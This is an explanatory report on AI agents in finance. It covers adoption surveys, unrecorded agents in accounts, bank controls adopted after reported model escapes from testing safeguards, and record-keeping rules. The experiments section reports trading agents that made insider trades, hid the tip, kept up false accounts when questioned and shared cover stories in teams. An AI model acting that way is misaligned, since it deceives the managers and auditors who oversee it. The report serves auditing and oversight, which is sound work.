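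The group also had to hire an independent consultant with experience in quantitative investing. The consultant would examine how the firm described its coding process to investors, reported and documented errors after a model's release, and kept old versions of the code. Two further reviews would follow, at the end of the 2012 and 2013 financial years.

The law firm Cadwalader objected to part of the SEC's reasoning in *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011). It questioned what compliance staff could contribute to developing complex models, and suggested that they instead make sure their firm has suitable procedures and follows them. This is a fair point about the first 26 months, when finding the error required someone who could read the code, but it is less persuasive about the months after June 2009. A compliance officer doesn't need to understand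 an optimizer to see that the firm must not tell clients a risk control works when its own staff know it doesn't.

The new reporting lines still had weak points. The compliance committee consisted of senior executives from the group's own companies, including the research centre, so an anonymous report could reach someone it concerned. Reporting to the board would not have been a fully reliable safeguard in 2009 either, because the chairman was keeping the error secret. The consultant was better protected, since it reported to the SEC's staff as well as to the firm, and the firm could not dismiss the consultant without the staff's written approval.

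## What banks and asset managers found about AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Few financial firms say they give AI agents as much freedom as AXA Rosenberg gave its model in 2007. Most firms that answered an official British survey use agents, but hardly any give them much autonomy. Asset managers have so far mostly announced agents that do research or execute orders under human oversight.

### Research, recommendation and execution

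The quantitative equity unit of Man Group, a British hedge fund manager, confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, one of the better-known systems. The CFA Institute describes AlphaGPT as autonomously generating trading ideas, writing the code for them and testing them on past data. These steps are research, and a tested idea still has to enter a live portfolio before anyone trades on it, so this autonomy doesn't make AlphaGPT a portfolio agent.

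According to the same blog post, BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing workflows across more than $21 trillion of assets. That figure doesn't measure how much AI agents manage, because a rebalancing workflow can be a fixed rule, like the five-point band in the 66/34 portfolio. The post's opening example, a portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 a.m. while its managers sleep, is hypothetical.

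Some investors want agents to recommend whole portfolios. Mannix (2026), in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, presents agents as a way to help human managers analyse investments and risks at scale. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) reviews a system of about fifty agents that Ang and two co-authors have proposed. The agents would forecast markets, construct portfolios, and criticize and vote on one another's work, within a written investment policy. One agent would compare past forecasts with actual returns and rewrite the others' code and instructions.

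The review treats the system as a research prototype that is probably not close to use with clients' money. Agents built on the same language model tend to endorse each other's work, so fifty votes may be worth little more than one. The system would also be hard to audit because it would rewrite its own instructions as part of its normal work, whereas at Two Sigma a person changed live parameters against the firm's wishes.

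Execution is a narrower task. Software that executes a sale of 6 million euros may choose the time and venue, but someone else has already decided the amount. It doesn't need a language model to make those choices. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers AI-driven execution at the asset manager Acadian, whose deputy chief investment officer says it works under human oversight.

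JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that major US banks are giving agents real jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Both reports can be true, because an agent can work on a trading desk without deciding trades, for example by collecting prices or drafting orders for a person to approve.

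### What the surveys count

The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that use in autonomous trading and execution remains limited. According to 凤凰网's report on the survey, 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expect agents to execute trades within the next year.

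About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the 2% probably represents about two firms. Even if the respondents were a random sample of UK financial firms, the true share could be between roughly 0.2% and 7%. The survey also relied on firms' own reports, which could include the autonomy that management had granted but not agents that management didn't know about.

The Bank's 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but the two figures aren't comparable. According to the technology news site The Stack, the earlier figure was the share of AI use cases with fully autonomous decision-making. One firm can have dozens of use cases, and a use case need not involve an agent.

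Surveys outside Britain also find that agents are common but seldom mature. Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and about 21% have moved past the pilot stage. The law firm suspects that most of the latter are fintechs with products built for narrow, repeatable tasks. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey of capital markets in which nearly half of the firms have generative AI in production, a category that includes chatbots that take no actions.

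*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises caution about all such claims because firms have no clear definition of agentic AI. One bank may count a program that sorts emails as agentic, while another counts only systems that plan several steps ahead.

No central bank or securities regulator appears to have published a figure for how many firms have agents missing from their inventories. The nearest figure comes from a 2026 survey of 340 financial institutions by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The technology vendor Cognetryx reports that 62% said they were running agents, 27% said they weren't, and 11% (about 37 institutions) didn't know. The 11% can't be used to estimate how many inventories are incomplete, because some people who answered "don't know" may have been the wrong people to ask, and a firm that correctly says it runs agents may still have an incomplete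 list of them.

### Traders and their managers disagree about the pace

Traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic traders were "a long way off". St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, attributes this to the risk that an agent goes rogue and the value of relationships between people. Traders have an interest in this forecast, but the UK survey also supports it, at least for the next year.

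Another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, reports that DekaBank and BNPP AM see hedging, managing risk positions and bond markets as well suited to automation. One senior decision-maker wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager. If each agent made 60 decisions a day, the risk manager would have one minute per decision in an eight-hour day. A firm could truthfully call this human oversight, but the risk manager could hardly check the reasons for each trade.

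The traders' forecast is about when agents will take over a trader's job. A firm can have an agent it doesn't know about long before then, because a single employee or customer can connect one.

### Three ways an unknown agent can appear

| Route | Login the agent uses | Public evidence in finance |
|---|---|---|
| A customer lets an outside agent into an account | The customer's | Reports from several large US banks |
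| An employee connects an agent without approval | The employee's or the desk's | Warnings and survey answers, but no known trading case |
| An approved agent exceeds its role | Its own, or a shared service credential | New precautions at banks, but no known trading case |

Each route leaves an investigator with different people to question. A bank can ask the customer what an outside agent was supposed to do, and an asset manager can ask the analyst who connected an unapproved one. An approved agent should have an owner and a written purpose, and the investigator can compare that purpose with what the agent did.

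### Outside agents in customers' accounts

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorized third-party agents inside customer accounts (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). In most cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a username and password. Most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, so the banks considered these agents unauthorized even when the customer had agreed to their use.

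A login check only tests whether the password is right, so an agent with the customer's login looks like the customer. Banks often add a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, but the customer can give the agent that too. An agent working in the customer's own browser may also use the customer's usual device and internet connection. The bank's log then shows the customer signing in and making a transfer, and every entry is formally correct.

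The signs reported so far are behavioural, with some banks tracking agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The second sign is hard to interpret because a bank normally sees the transfer but not the instruction behind it. The agent may have misread a request, or the customer may have asked for that transfer and later regretted it. Mills writes that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. One executive couldn't always tell an authorized agent from one that had gained access by itself.

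The evidence comes mainly from unnamed people, and there are no published figures for the number of accounts or the money lost. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That doesn't necessarily contradict the report, since an agent that a customer has given access may not count as rogue.

The banks responded mainly by blocking or restricting agents. Sources told Axios that Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting them. Banks are rewriting their terms of service, and a Chase spokesperson said customers should not give their passwords to anyone. Some banks are planning how to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after a serious incident.

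Most banks already give agents read-only access, or are moving towards it, so that agents can see balances and transactions but not move money. If an agent has its own credential, the bank can also tell it apart from the customer, which it can't do with a shared password. A complete ban may work less well, because customers who want an agent can keep sharing their passwords and the bank still has to detect this.

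Some retail brokers take the opposite approach and openly connect customers' agents. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, wrote in August that brokers had been doing this for only six months. Robinhood, a US broker, says customers alone are responsible for how their agents are built and what they do. An open connection lets the broker record that an agent placed the order, but it doesn't settle who should pay for a mistake.

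These cases involve customers' own accounts, not portfolios that a firm manages for clients. But an asset manager is also a customer of its brokers. If an analyst gives an agent the trading desk's login for a broker's website, the broker faces the same problem as the banks, and its records will show the agent's order as coming from the desk.

### An employee's unapproved agent

Employees may be able to set up an agent at work without anyone's help. NHIMG, a website about the security of software identities, warns that when bank employees reach AI tools through personal accounts, the bank's login and monitoring systems no longer track what happens. It adds that agents can act through service accounts and keys with no individual accountable. This undermines the separation of duties, the rule that the person who proposes a transaction should not also approve it. In the 66/34 portfolio, an agent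 with a powerful enough service credential might both enter and approve the 11 million euro sale.

An AI tool can end up deciding trades even without a connection to the order system. An analyst might paste the portfolio's holdings into a chatbot every morning and enter whatever trades it suggests. The firm would have an accurate record of who placed each order but not of how it was chosen. Blocking service credentials would not stop this, and the analyst might not think of it as using an agent.

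An agent may also come with software the firm has bought. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Such a firm could miss a new feature that acts on data instead of just displaying it. These figures do not show that this has happened with trading software.

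Wong (2026) argues in *Who's counting the agent army?* that agents are growing faster than the controls to manage them. This is plausible because an employee can connect an agent in an afternoon, while a committee may take weeks to review it.

### Approved agents and tighter controls at US banks

In November 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on agents they had developed themselves, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They acted because experimental OpenAI models had escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

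Four people told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities and adding agents to their identity and access-management programmes, which track who may use which system. Testing environments also have to be kept separate from daily operations. Only one source described limits on how long an agent can keep working, steps to keep passwords and records out of its reach, and backup plans in case a bank has to shut it down.

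For an agent that manages the 66/34 portfolio, the measures could work like this:

- **Credentials:** The agent can propose trades for this portfolio only, and cannot approve them.
- **Time limits:** It runs for 30 minutes on the day of the scheduled check. It can't respond to a news story the next afternoon.
- **Separate records:** It sends its log to a system that it cannot edit, so neither a fault nor a bad instruction can make it erase the log.
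- **Identity management:** It has its own name and a human owner, and its orders no longer look like the desk's.

The shutdown plan is harder to design. Suppose the firm stops the agent after it sells 6 million euros of shares but before it buys the bonds. The portfolio then holds 60 million in shares, 34 million in bonds and 6 million in cash. Shares are back at their target weight, but the clients miss any rise in bond prices on the 6 million until someone buys the bonds. The plan therefore has to name a person who can finish or reverse the trade.

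American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a similar warning that abruptly stopping an AI system while it is processing payments can itself be an incident, so a bank should be able to slow the system, restrict it or put a person in charge before stopping it completely. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that supervisors had started asking whether banks could shut systems down and who had the authority to intervene.

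JPMorgan Chase had described many of these controls in July, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The bank wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, and to reconstruct who authorized each important action and under what scope. It also suggests looking at how often people approve, change or override an agent's proposals, since a reviewer who approves everything may not be checking them.

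JPMorgan Chase acknowledges that many of these practices are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It also asks regulators not to require the same controls for every agent. A program that summarizes research needs fewer controls than one that places orders, but a large bank also has an interest in deciding for itself which of its systems are risky.

The new controls apply only to agents that the bank knows about. Giving an approved agent a credential with limited permissions won't restrict a second agent that an analyst has connected through the desk's login, unless the bank also checks who or what is using that login.

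### Why the lack of a public case is weak evidence

No public report appears to describe an unrecorded agent trading inside a financial firm. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classified the central bank's June warning about trading agents as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The database relies on published reports, so it can't include cases that firms missed or didn't disclose.

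A firm may miss an AI agent that trades without an audit trail because its orders look normal. Some older methods of catching hidden trading also work less well on software. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, points out that companies make traders take time off because a fraud may surface when they aren't there to keep it going. An agent can keep trading while the analyst who connected it is on holiday. The firm would have to suspend the agent's login to get the same effect, and it can't do that deliberately unless it knows the agent exists.

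A firm that finds an agent has reasons to keep quiet, especially if clients lost money. About two years passed between the first altered parameters at Two Sigma and the first press reports. AXA Rosenberg's clients learned of the error three years after it went into use. With similar delays, the public would learn of an agent that started trading in January 2026 in 2028 or 2029.

The lack of public cases does little to rule out hidden ones. Suppose there are 20 cases, and each independently has a 10% chance of having become public by now. The chance that none of them is public is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With five cases, it is 59%. If each case has only a 2% chance of having become public, the chance that all 20 are still hidden is 67%. The 10% and 2% figures are invented, but a low chance of disclosure seems realistic for something so new.

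The adoption figures are a better reason to think such cases are rare. An agent needs access to an order system or a broker to place trades, and few firms plan to let agents execute trades soon. But those plans cover only the access firms intend to grant, and an analyst can give an agent the desk's login without telling anyone.

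## Experiments on trading agents: what their own explanations are worth

When a firm discovers an unrecorded agent, asking it why it traded can help an investigator decide what to check, but the answer is not reliable evidence on its own. Researchers have tested such explanations by controlling what a trading agent knows and comparing its explanation with what it did. The explanations were often false or incomplete, even when someone asked a direct question.

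### A false reason for an insider trade

In the best-known test, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. The model received an insider tip while under pressure to perform, and later had to report its trade to a fictional manager. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt did not directly tell the model to lie.

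Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4 used the insider tip in most runs and usually gave the manager a false reason for the trade, which would have misled an auditor who relied on its report. They also varied how strongly the instructions discouraged illegal trading. The strongest wording brought the rate of insider trades close to zero but did not eliminate them, so an auditor can't conclude that a particular trade was legal just because the prompt banned insider trading.

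### Asking the agent directly

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenario for a test closer to an investigation. It ran seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each agent saw a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about an imminent merger. After the trade and the report, the manager asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger in advance.

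Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of runs, they also concealed the tip in the report and kept up the false account when the manager asked. An investigator usually gets involved after a suspicious trade, so the more useful figure is the share of insider trades that agents both concealed and lied about when asked, which is about 88% (31.0/35.4).

| | Insider trades, % of runs | False account kept up, % of runs | False accounts per 100 insider trades |
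|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 35.4 | 31.0 | 88 |
| Teams of three | 68.2 | 62.2 | 91 |
| Teams after honesty training | 37 | 30 | 81 |

In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported to the manager. Teams made insider trades almost twice as often as single agents, but were only slightly more likely to keep up a false account afterwards. Some teams developed shared cover stories. Questioning people separately can expose contradictions between their accounts, but this works less well on agents that have read the same discussion.

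The honesty training used general examples, none about insider trading. It nearly halved insider trades, but trained teams that made one still usually gave a false account of it. Another method has a larger model write its own answers and trains it to match the word choices of a small, honest model. In teams that had ethical instructions and faced a threat to the organization's survival, this cut sustained false accounts from 80% of runs to 3%. However, a firm that finds an unknown agent can't choose how the agent's model was trained.

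In one run, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had acted on insider information and should deny it. It then told the manager that its algorithms had identified market trends. An investigator who read the private reasoning would have found the true reason, but the manager saw only the reply.

All of these percentages come from a fixed text scenario, with another language model as the judge. The seven models are also less capable than the best current ones, so the figures don't predict how often a particular firm's agent would give a false account.

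### Reasons made up after the trade

An agent can also give a false explanation without concealing anything. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which someone asks a language model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the person asks for the number and the model answers 7. Suppose the model always picks its most likely next word until the last question, and picks at random only when it names the number. Every repeat of the game then reaches that question in an identical state, yet the answers can differ. The model therefore can't have chosen a different number in each game before the question.

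When someone asks an agent why it sold 11 million euros of shares, it may answer in the same way, by reading that it sold and writing a reason that fits. Ren and colleagues cite evidence of a related problem in financial classification, where the inputs that models said mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers.

Shkolnikov also objects to reading the 2023 experiment as proof that GPT-4 had developed its own aim to deceive, because the researchers had supplied the role and the goal. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the model's report more useful to an auditor. It matters more when the firm decides how to prevent a repeat. Rewriting the prompt may help if pressure in the prompt led to the false report, but the firm may need a different model if the training is responsible.

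The guessing game suggests an easy way to check an agent's explanation. The firm can copy the agent, ask 20 copies the same question separately and compare the answers. If the copies give five incompatible reasons, at least four are wrong. If they all give the same reason, it could still be wrong, because identical copies can make the same mistake.

### Stated reasons with real money at stake

Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1, let language models trade with real money. In the first contest, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each, the same prompt and only numerical market data, according to its own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models traded crypto perpetuals, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and never expire. With each trade, the model had to supply a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. The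 trades are on a public blockchain, so outsiders can compare the explanations with a record that the models could not edit.

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four of the six models lost money and that ChatGPT lost 63% of its funds. Ren and colleagues report that the models' stated confidence did not track their performance. In one test, a model's visible reasoning also differed from its internal reasoning. An investigator therefore has no reason to trust an explanation more because the agent sounds certain.

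Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. According to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. Two weeks is too short to judge trading skill, but the differences in behaviour are harder to attribute to luck. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. A firm that recovers an unrecorded agent's prompt may therefore still know little about how the agent traded.

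### Rerunning the decision

Replay tests what the agent does, so it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. The best-known figures come from Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, which reports 4,705 runs on invented compliance alerts, data errors and proposed portfolio trades.

The study became known for finding that small models repeated their decisions more consistently than large ones. Frontier models, the most advanced at the time, repeated their decisions in 50% to 96% of cases. Small models with 7 to 20 billion parameters almost always repeated theirs but were only 20% to 42% accurate. Ren and colleagues cite these figures in their November 2026 survey and conclude that no model was both repeatable and accurate.

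However, Khatchadourian had corrected the study in September. The portfolio task contained inconsistent totals and labels, so the correction excludes it as evidence and withdraws the claim of a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy. The 20% accuracy figure and both ends of the 50% to 96% range came from that task. The table shows the ranges for the other two tasks, excluding a small model that did not use the tools.

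| | Figures often cited | Without the portfolio task |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models: same decision in every run | 50–96% of cases | 64–94% of cases |
| Small models: same decision in every run | Nearly perfect | 84–100% of cases |
| Frontier models: match with the expected answer | Variable | 14–69% |
| Small models: match with the expected answer | 20–42% | 35–43% |

The remaining data still show that an agent can be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made the same decision on every run of each compliance alert. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although that was the expected answer for only 20%. This limited its maximum possible score to 44%, and it scored 38%.

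Newer models also reach the same decision by different routes. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each compliance and data case. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs gave its most common decision. This implies that all three runs agreed in at least 83% to 85% of cases, which is within the range for the older models. But only 45% to 52% of runs followed the most common path when the comparison included the tools' inputs and results.

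In one data case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated the problem each time. On one run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing. On the other two, it found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. A reviewer who saw only the decisions and the list of tools would not have known that the model made one of those decisions without finding a precedent.

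### What a failed replay proves

When a rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be chance, an updated model or a difference in the inputs. Suppose the agent that sold 11 million euros of shares would repeat the sale in 85% of reruns if the stored inputs were complete, but in only 30% if the firm had failed to store a news story that influenced the decision. These rates are invented, but an auditor could estimate real ones by testing the agent on similar cases.

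A failed rerun is then 4.7 times as likely if the story is missing (70% against 15%). An auditor who put the chance of a missing story at 10% before a failed rerun should raise it to about 34% afterwards, which justifies a closer look but is far from proof. Twenty reruns are much more informative, because the auditor would expect about 17 matches with complete inputs and only about six without the story.

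Six matches out of 20 could result from an update to the model rather than a falsified record, so the auditor first has to confirm that the original version is still running. An agent that ignores its mandate every time could match all 20 times, so a perfect score would not prove that the sale was authorized.

Replay can also miss gaps in the records. In another test, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the records still matched each other perfectly. A check for required tools caught only half of the deletions, because the other runs did not require any tools. A comparison with a separate log of completed calls caught all of them.

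A firm that didn't record its agent's inputs has none to replay. It can buy old prices and news from a data vendor, but it may not be able to recreate what the agent had in its memory on the day of the trade. If the rerun differs from the original, the firm can't tell whether the agent is inconsistent or its guess about the inputs was wrong.

### Finding the agent at fault in a team

If several agents share the work, an investigator also has to find out where a bad decision began. The agent that placed the order may have acted correctly on a false report from another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. These systems were answering general questions, not trading.

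Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which the study defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, almost half an hour on each, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements.

The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It was best at identifying the responsible agent when it saw the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the decisive step when it read the log one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% for random guessing.

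On long logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step fell to almost zero. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently do better, although current models may. On logs from the one hand-designed system, reading the whole log got within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time. An investigator could use such a result to decide which part of a log to read first.

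The methods were more useful across many failures than for a single one. All three correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system caused the most failures. That might be enough for a firm with months of trades by a team of agents to decide which agent to suspend, but it would not explain any particular trade.

### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents on five levels, based on whether it is a claim, an observation or an inference, how well testing supports it, and whether the agent could have changed it. The table gives examples of these levels for the 11 million euro sale, starting with the weakest.

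| Level | Evidence about the sale |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its stated reason for lowering the share target to 55% |
| Internal records | Logs of its orders, tool calls and memory |
| Re-performance and stress testing | Reruns of the decision with and without a news story |
| Model inspection | Measurements of activity inside the language model |
| External confirmation | The broker's record of the sale |

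The ranking measures how independent the evidence is, not how much it explains. The broker's record is the strongest evidence that the sale took place, but it contains nothing about the 55% target. The agent's account covers the target directly but is the least reliable evidence. Reruns partly make up for this by showing whether the decision depends on a particular input. Model inspection could reveal more, but many of its methods need access to the model's internals, which firms that rent a model usually don't have.

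The survey also examined what published studies record about agents, and found that reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common. Few studies linked orders to the intent behind them, documented human intervention, used external records or replayed decisions on identical inputs. No study had a complete decision record. Alpha Arena came as close as any, with inputs, reasoning and links to orders, but it did not record the model version, the configuration or any human intervention. The design by Gong and colleagues covered approvals and order links but not the agent's reasoning.

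Individual results are worth checking in the original papers because the coding is provisional and the replay figures are uncorrected. Neither problem undermines the broader pattern, since an agent's reasoning text is much easier to save than evidence of who approved its order.

### Using an explanation as a lead

A firm that finds an unrecorded agent should still ask it for an explanation. The answer may include something an investigator can check, and without a log it may be the best place to start. In the survey's invented Nvidia case, the agent gives the upgrade as its reason for buying. This doesn't prove that the upgrade caused the order, but it leads a reviewer to the tampered headline.

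Suppose the agent behind the 11 million euro sale says it lowered the share target because of a central bank warning on Tuesday. The investigator can check whether the bank issued the warning and when it reached the firm's news feed. If the warning arrived after the order, the explanation is false. If it arrived earlier, the explanation is possible, and the firm can test it by rerunning the decision with and without the warning, as far as the other inputs can be recreated.

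An explanation with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on price collusion in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. They also note that developers train some trading models by rewarding profitable or well-structured answers. This training also shapes the reasoning text, so the text may not show how the model reached its decision.

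Before questioning the agent, the investigator should stop it from trading and copy its prompt, settings and memory. Some agents store their conversations, so the questions could influence later answers. The memory may also contain the cause of the problem, since corrupted memory can lead to large losses without triggering risk limits.

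## Record-keeping rules and the guidance that leaves agents out

An investigator can copy an agent's prompt and memory only if the firm still has them, and a firm has less reason to keep them if no rule requires it. US and European rules require a record of every order, including orders from unapproved agents. They rarely require firms to keep an agent's prompts, retrieved data, memory or reasoning. Different rules apply to investment advisers, which manage clients' money, to broker-dealers, which execute trades, and to banks.

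| Firm | Rule or guidance | Must it keep the order? | Must it keep prompts, retrieved data, memory and reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment adviser | SEC Rule 204-2 | Yes | Not listed; some prompts and answers may count as communications about advice |
| Investment adviser | SEC Rule 206(4)-7 | Covered by Rule 204-2 | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |
| Broker-dealer | SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Yes | Not listed; some may count as business communications |
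| Broker-dealer | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Covered by Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | No |
| National bank trading for customers | 12 CFR Part 12 | Yes | Not listed |
| Large US bank | SR 26-2 | Not its subject | No; agents are outside its scope |
| EU firm | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Not their subject | Event logs only, and only for high-risk systems |

### Investment advisers

In the US, a firm that manages a portfolio like the 66/34 one would normally register with the SEC as an investment adviser. Rule 204-2 then requires it to write a memorandum of every order, showing the terms, the account, the date, the broker and whether the adviser used its own discretion. The memorandum must also identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order. The adviser must keep these records for at least five years.

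Most of this is easy to fill in for the 11 million euro sale, but the names are a problem. If the agent used the trading desk's login, the memorandum may name a trader who never saw the order, which would make the record false even though every field is filled in. The firm could instead name the analyst who connected the agent, but that analyst chose the software and may have had no opinion on the sale. The SEC doesn't appear to have explained whose name belongs there.

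Rule 204-2 also covers written communications the adviser sends or receives about advice it gives or proposes to give, and about placing orders. It is unsettled whether a prompt is such a communication. If an outside company hosts the language model, the firm sends that company text about a possible trade and gets text back, which fits the wording fairly well. But a firm wouldn't normally think of the figures it sends to a rented pricing program as correspondence.

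The argument for keeping prompts is weaker if the model runs on the firm's own computers, because this part of the rule doesn't mention internal messages. Two firms running the same agent with the same prompts could therefore have different duties, depending on where the model runs. An entry in the agent's memory is even harder to fit into the rule, because nobody sends or receives it.

The compliance rule, 206(4)-7, is less specific but broader. It requires advisers to adopt and follow written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it expected these policies to cover portfolio management, trading and the accurate creation of records. An adviser that has never considered how an employee might connect an agent to the order system would struggle to show that its policies were reasonably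 designed. The SEC's findings against Two Sigma included a compliance failure, even though the firm knew about all of its models.

Rule 206(4)-7 does not require an adviser to store prompts or reasoning. But if the adviser's own policy requires it and staff don't do it, the adviser has failed to follow its policy. That gives firms a reason to write policies that require only the records they can keep.

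### Broker-dealers

Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form it must keep them. Broker-dealers must keep order tickets and business communications for at least three years.

Under Rule 17a-4, a firm can keep electronic records in write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. Since 2023, it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, so that the firm can recreate the original record.

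The SEC calls this second option an audit trail, but it shows only what happened to the record, not the history of the decision behind it. If someone changed the ticket for the 11 million euro sale to 6 million, a compliant system would show both figures, when the change happened and who made it. It would not show why the agent wanted to sell 11 million, because nobody put that on the ticket.

Brokers must keep a wider range of communications than advisers, because their rule expressly includes messages within the firm that relate to its business. If three AI agents discuss a trade before one of them places it, their messages look much like a discussion between three employees. But programs have exchanged data inside brokerage firms for decades, and firms don't treat every exchange as a communication. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have specified which exchanges between programs count.

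Even if read broadly, these rules would apply only to text that exists. They don't require an agent to write out its reasoning, so a firm that configures its agent not to may have fewer records to keep than a more careful competitor.

The market access rule, 15c3-5, covers orders before they reach the market. A broker-dealer that has direct access to an exchange, or gives customers access, must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size looks erroneous. It must also restrict access to people and accounts it has approved. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

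These controls apply to all orders, including those from an unrecorded agent. If the broker's limit is 15 million euros per order, it will stop an agent that tries to sell 110 million by mistake but let the 11 million euro sale through. The access restriction should in principle keep an unapproved agent out, but if the agent uses an approved account, the broker may see nothing unusual. The chief executive could certify the controls in good faith while the agent was trading.

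FINRA has discussed agents but has so far written no rules for them. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs, recording which model version they used and tracking what agents do. These records would come closer to a decision record than those the SEC's rules require, but keeping them is optional. Ruppert states that FINRA's observations on agents create no new requirements and that existing rules, which are meant to be technology-neutral, still apply. FINRA doesn't appear to have published its next annual report by early December 2026.

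FINRA already requires the person mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares at a member firm to register as a securities trader. If an analyst connects an agent without telling anyone, probably nobody has registered for it. It is less clear whether an analyst who only writes a prompt has designed an algorithm, though changing "restore the 60% target" to "keep shares between 50% and 70%" changes the strategy as much as new code would.

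### Large US banks and the April 2026 guidance

Under Part 12 of the federal banking regulations, a national bank that trades securities for customers must keep a ticket for each order for three years. If it manages the portfolio as a trustee, it must also review the assets at least once a year. That review might reveal an unusual stock weighting but would not necessarily identify the agent responsible.

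Banks have lacked guidance on AI agents themselves since April 2026. Until then, they managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 that firms outside banking also came to use as a reference. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits.

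The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also included mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

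If a bank managed the 66/34 portfolio, the definition would probably exclude the portfolio's five-point band, which is simple arithmetic. The definition would cover a statistical model that forecast share returns or a risk model like AXA Rosenberg's, but not an agent that set the share weight.

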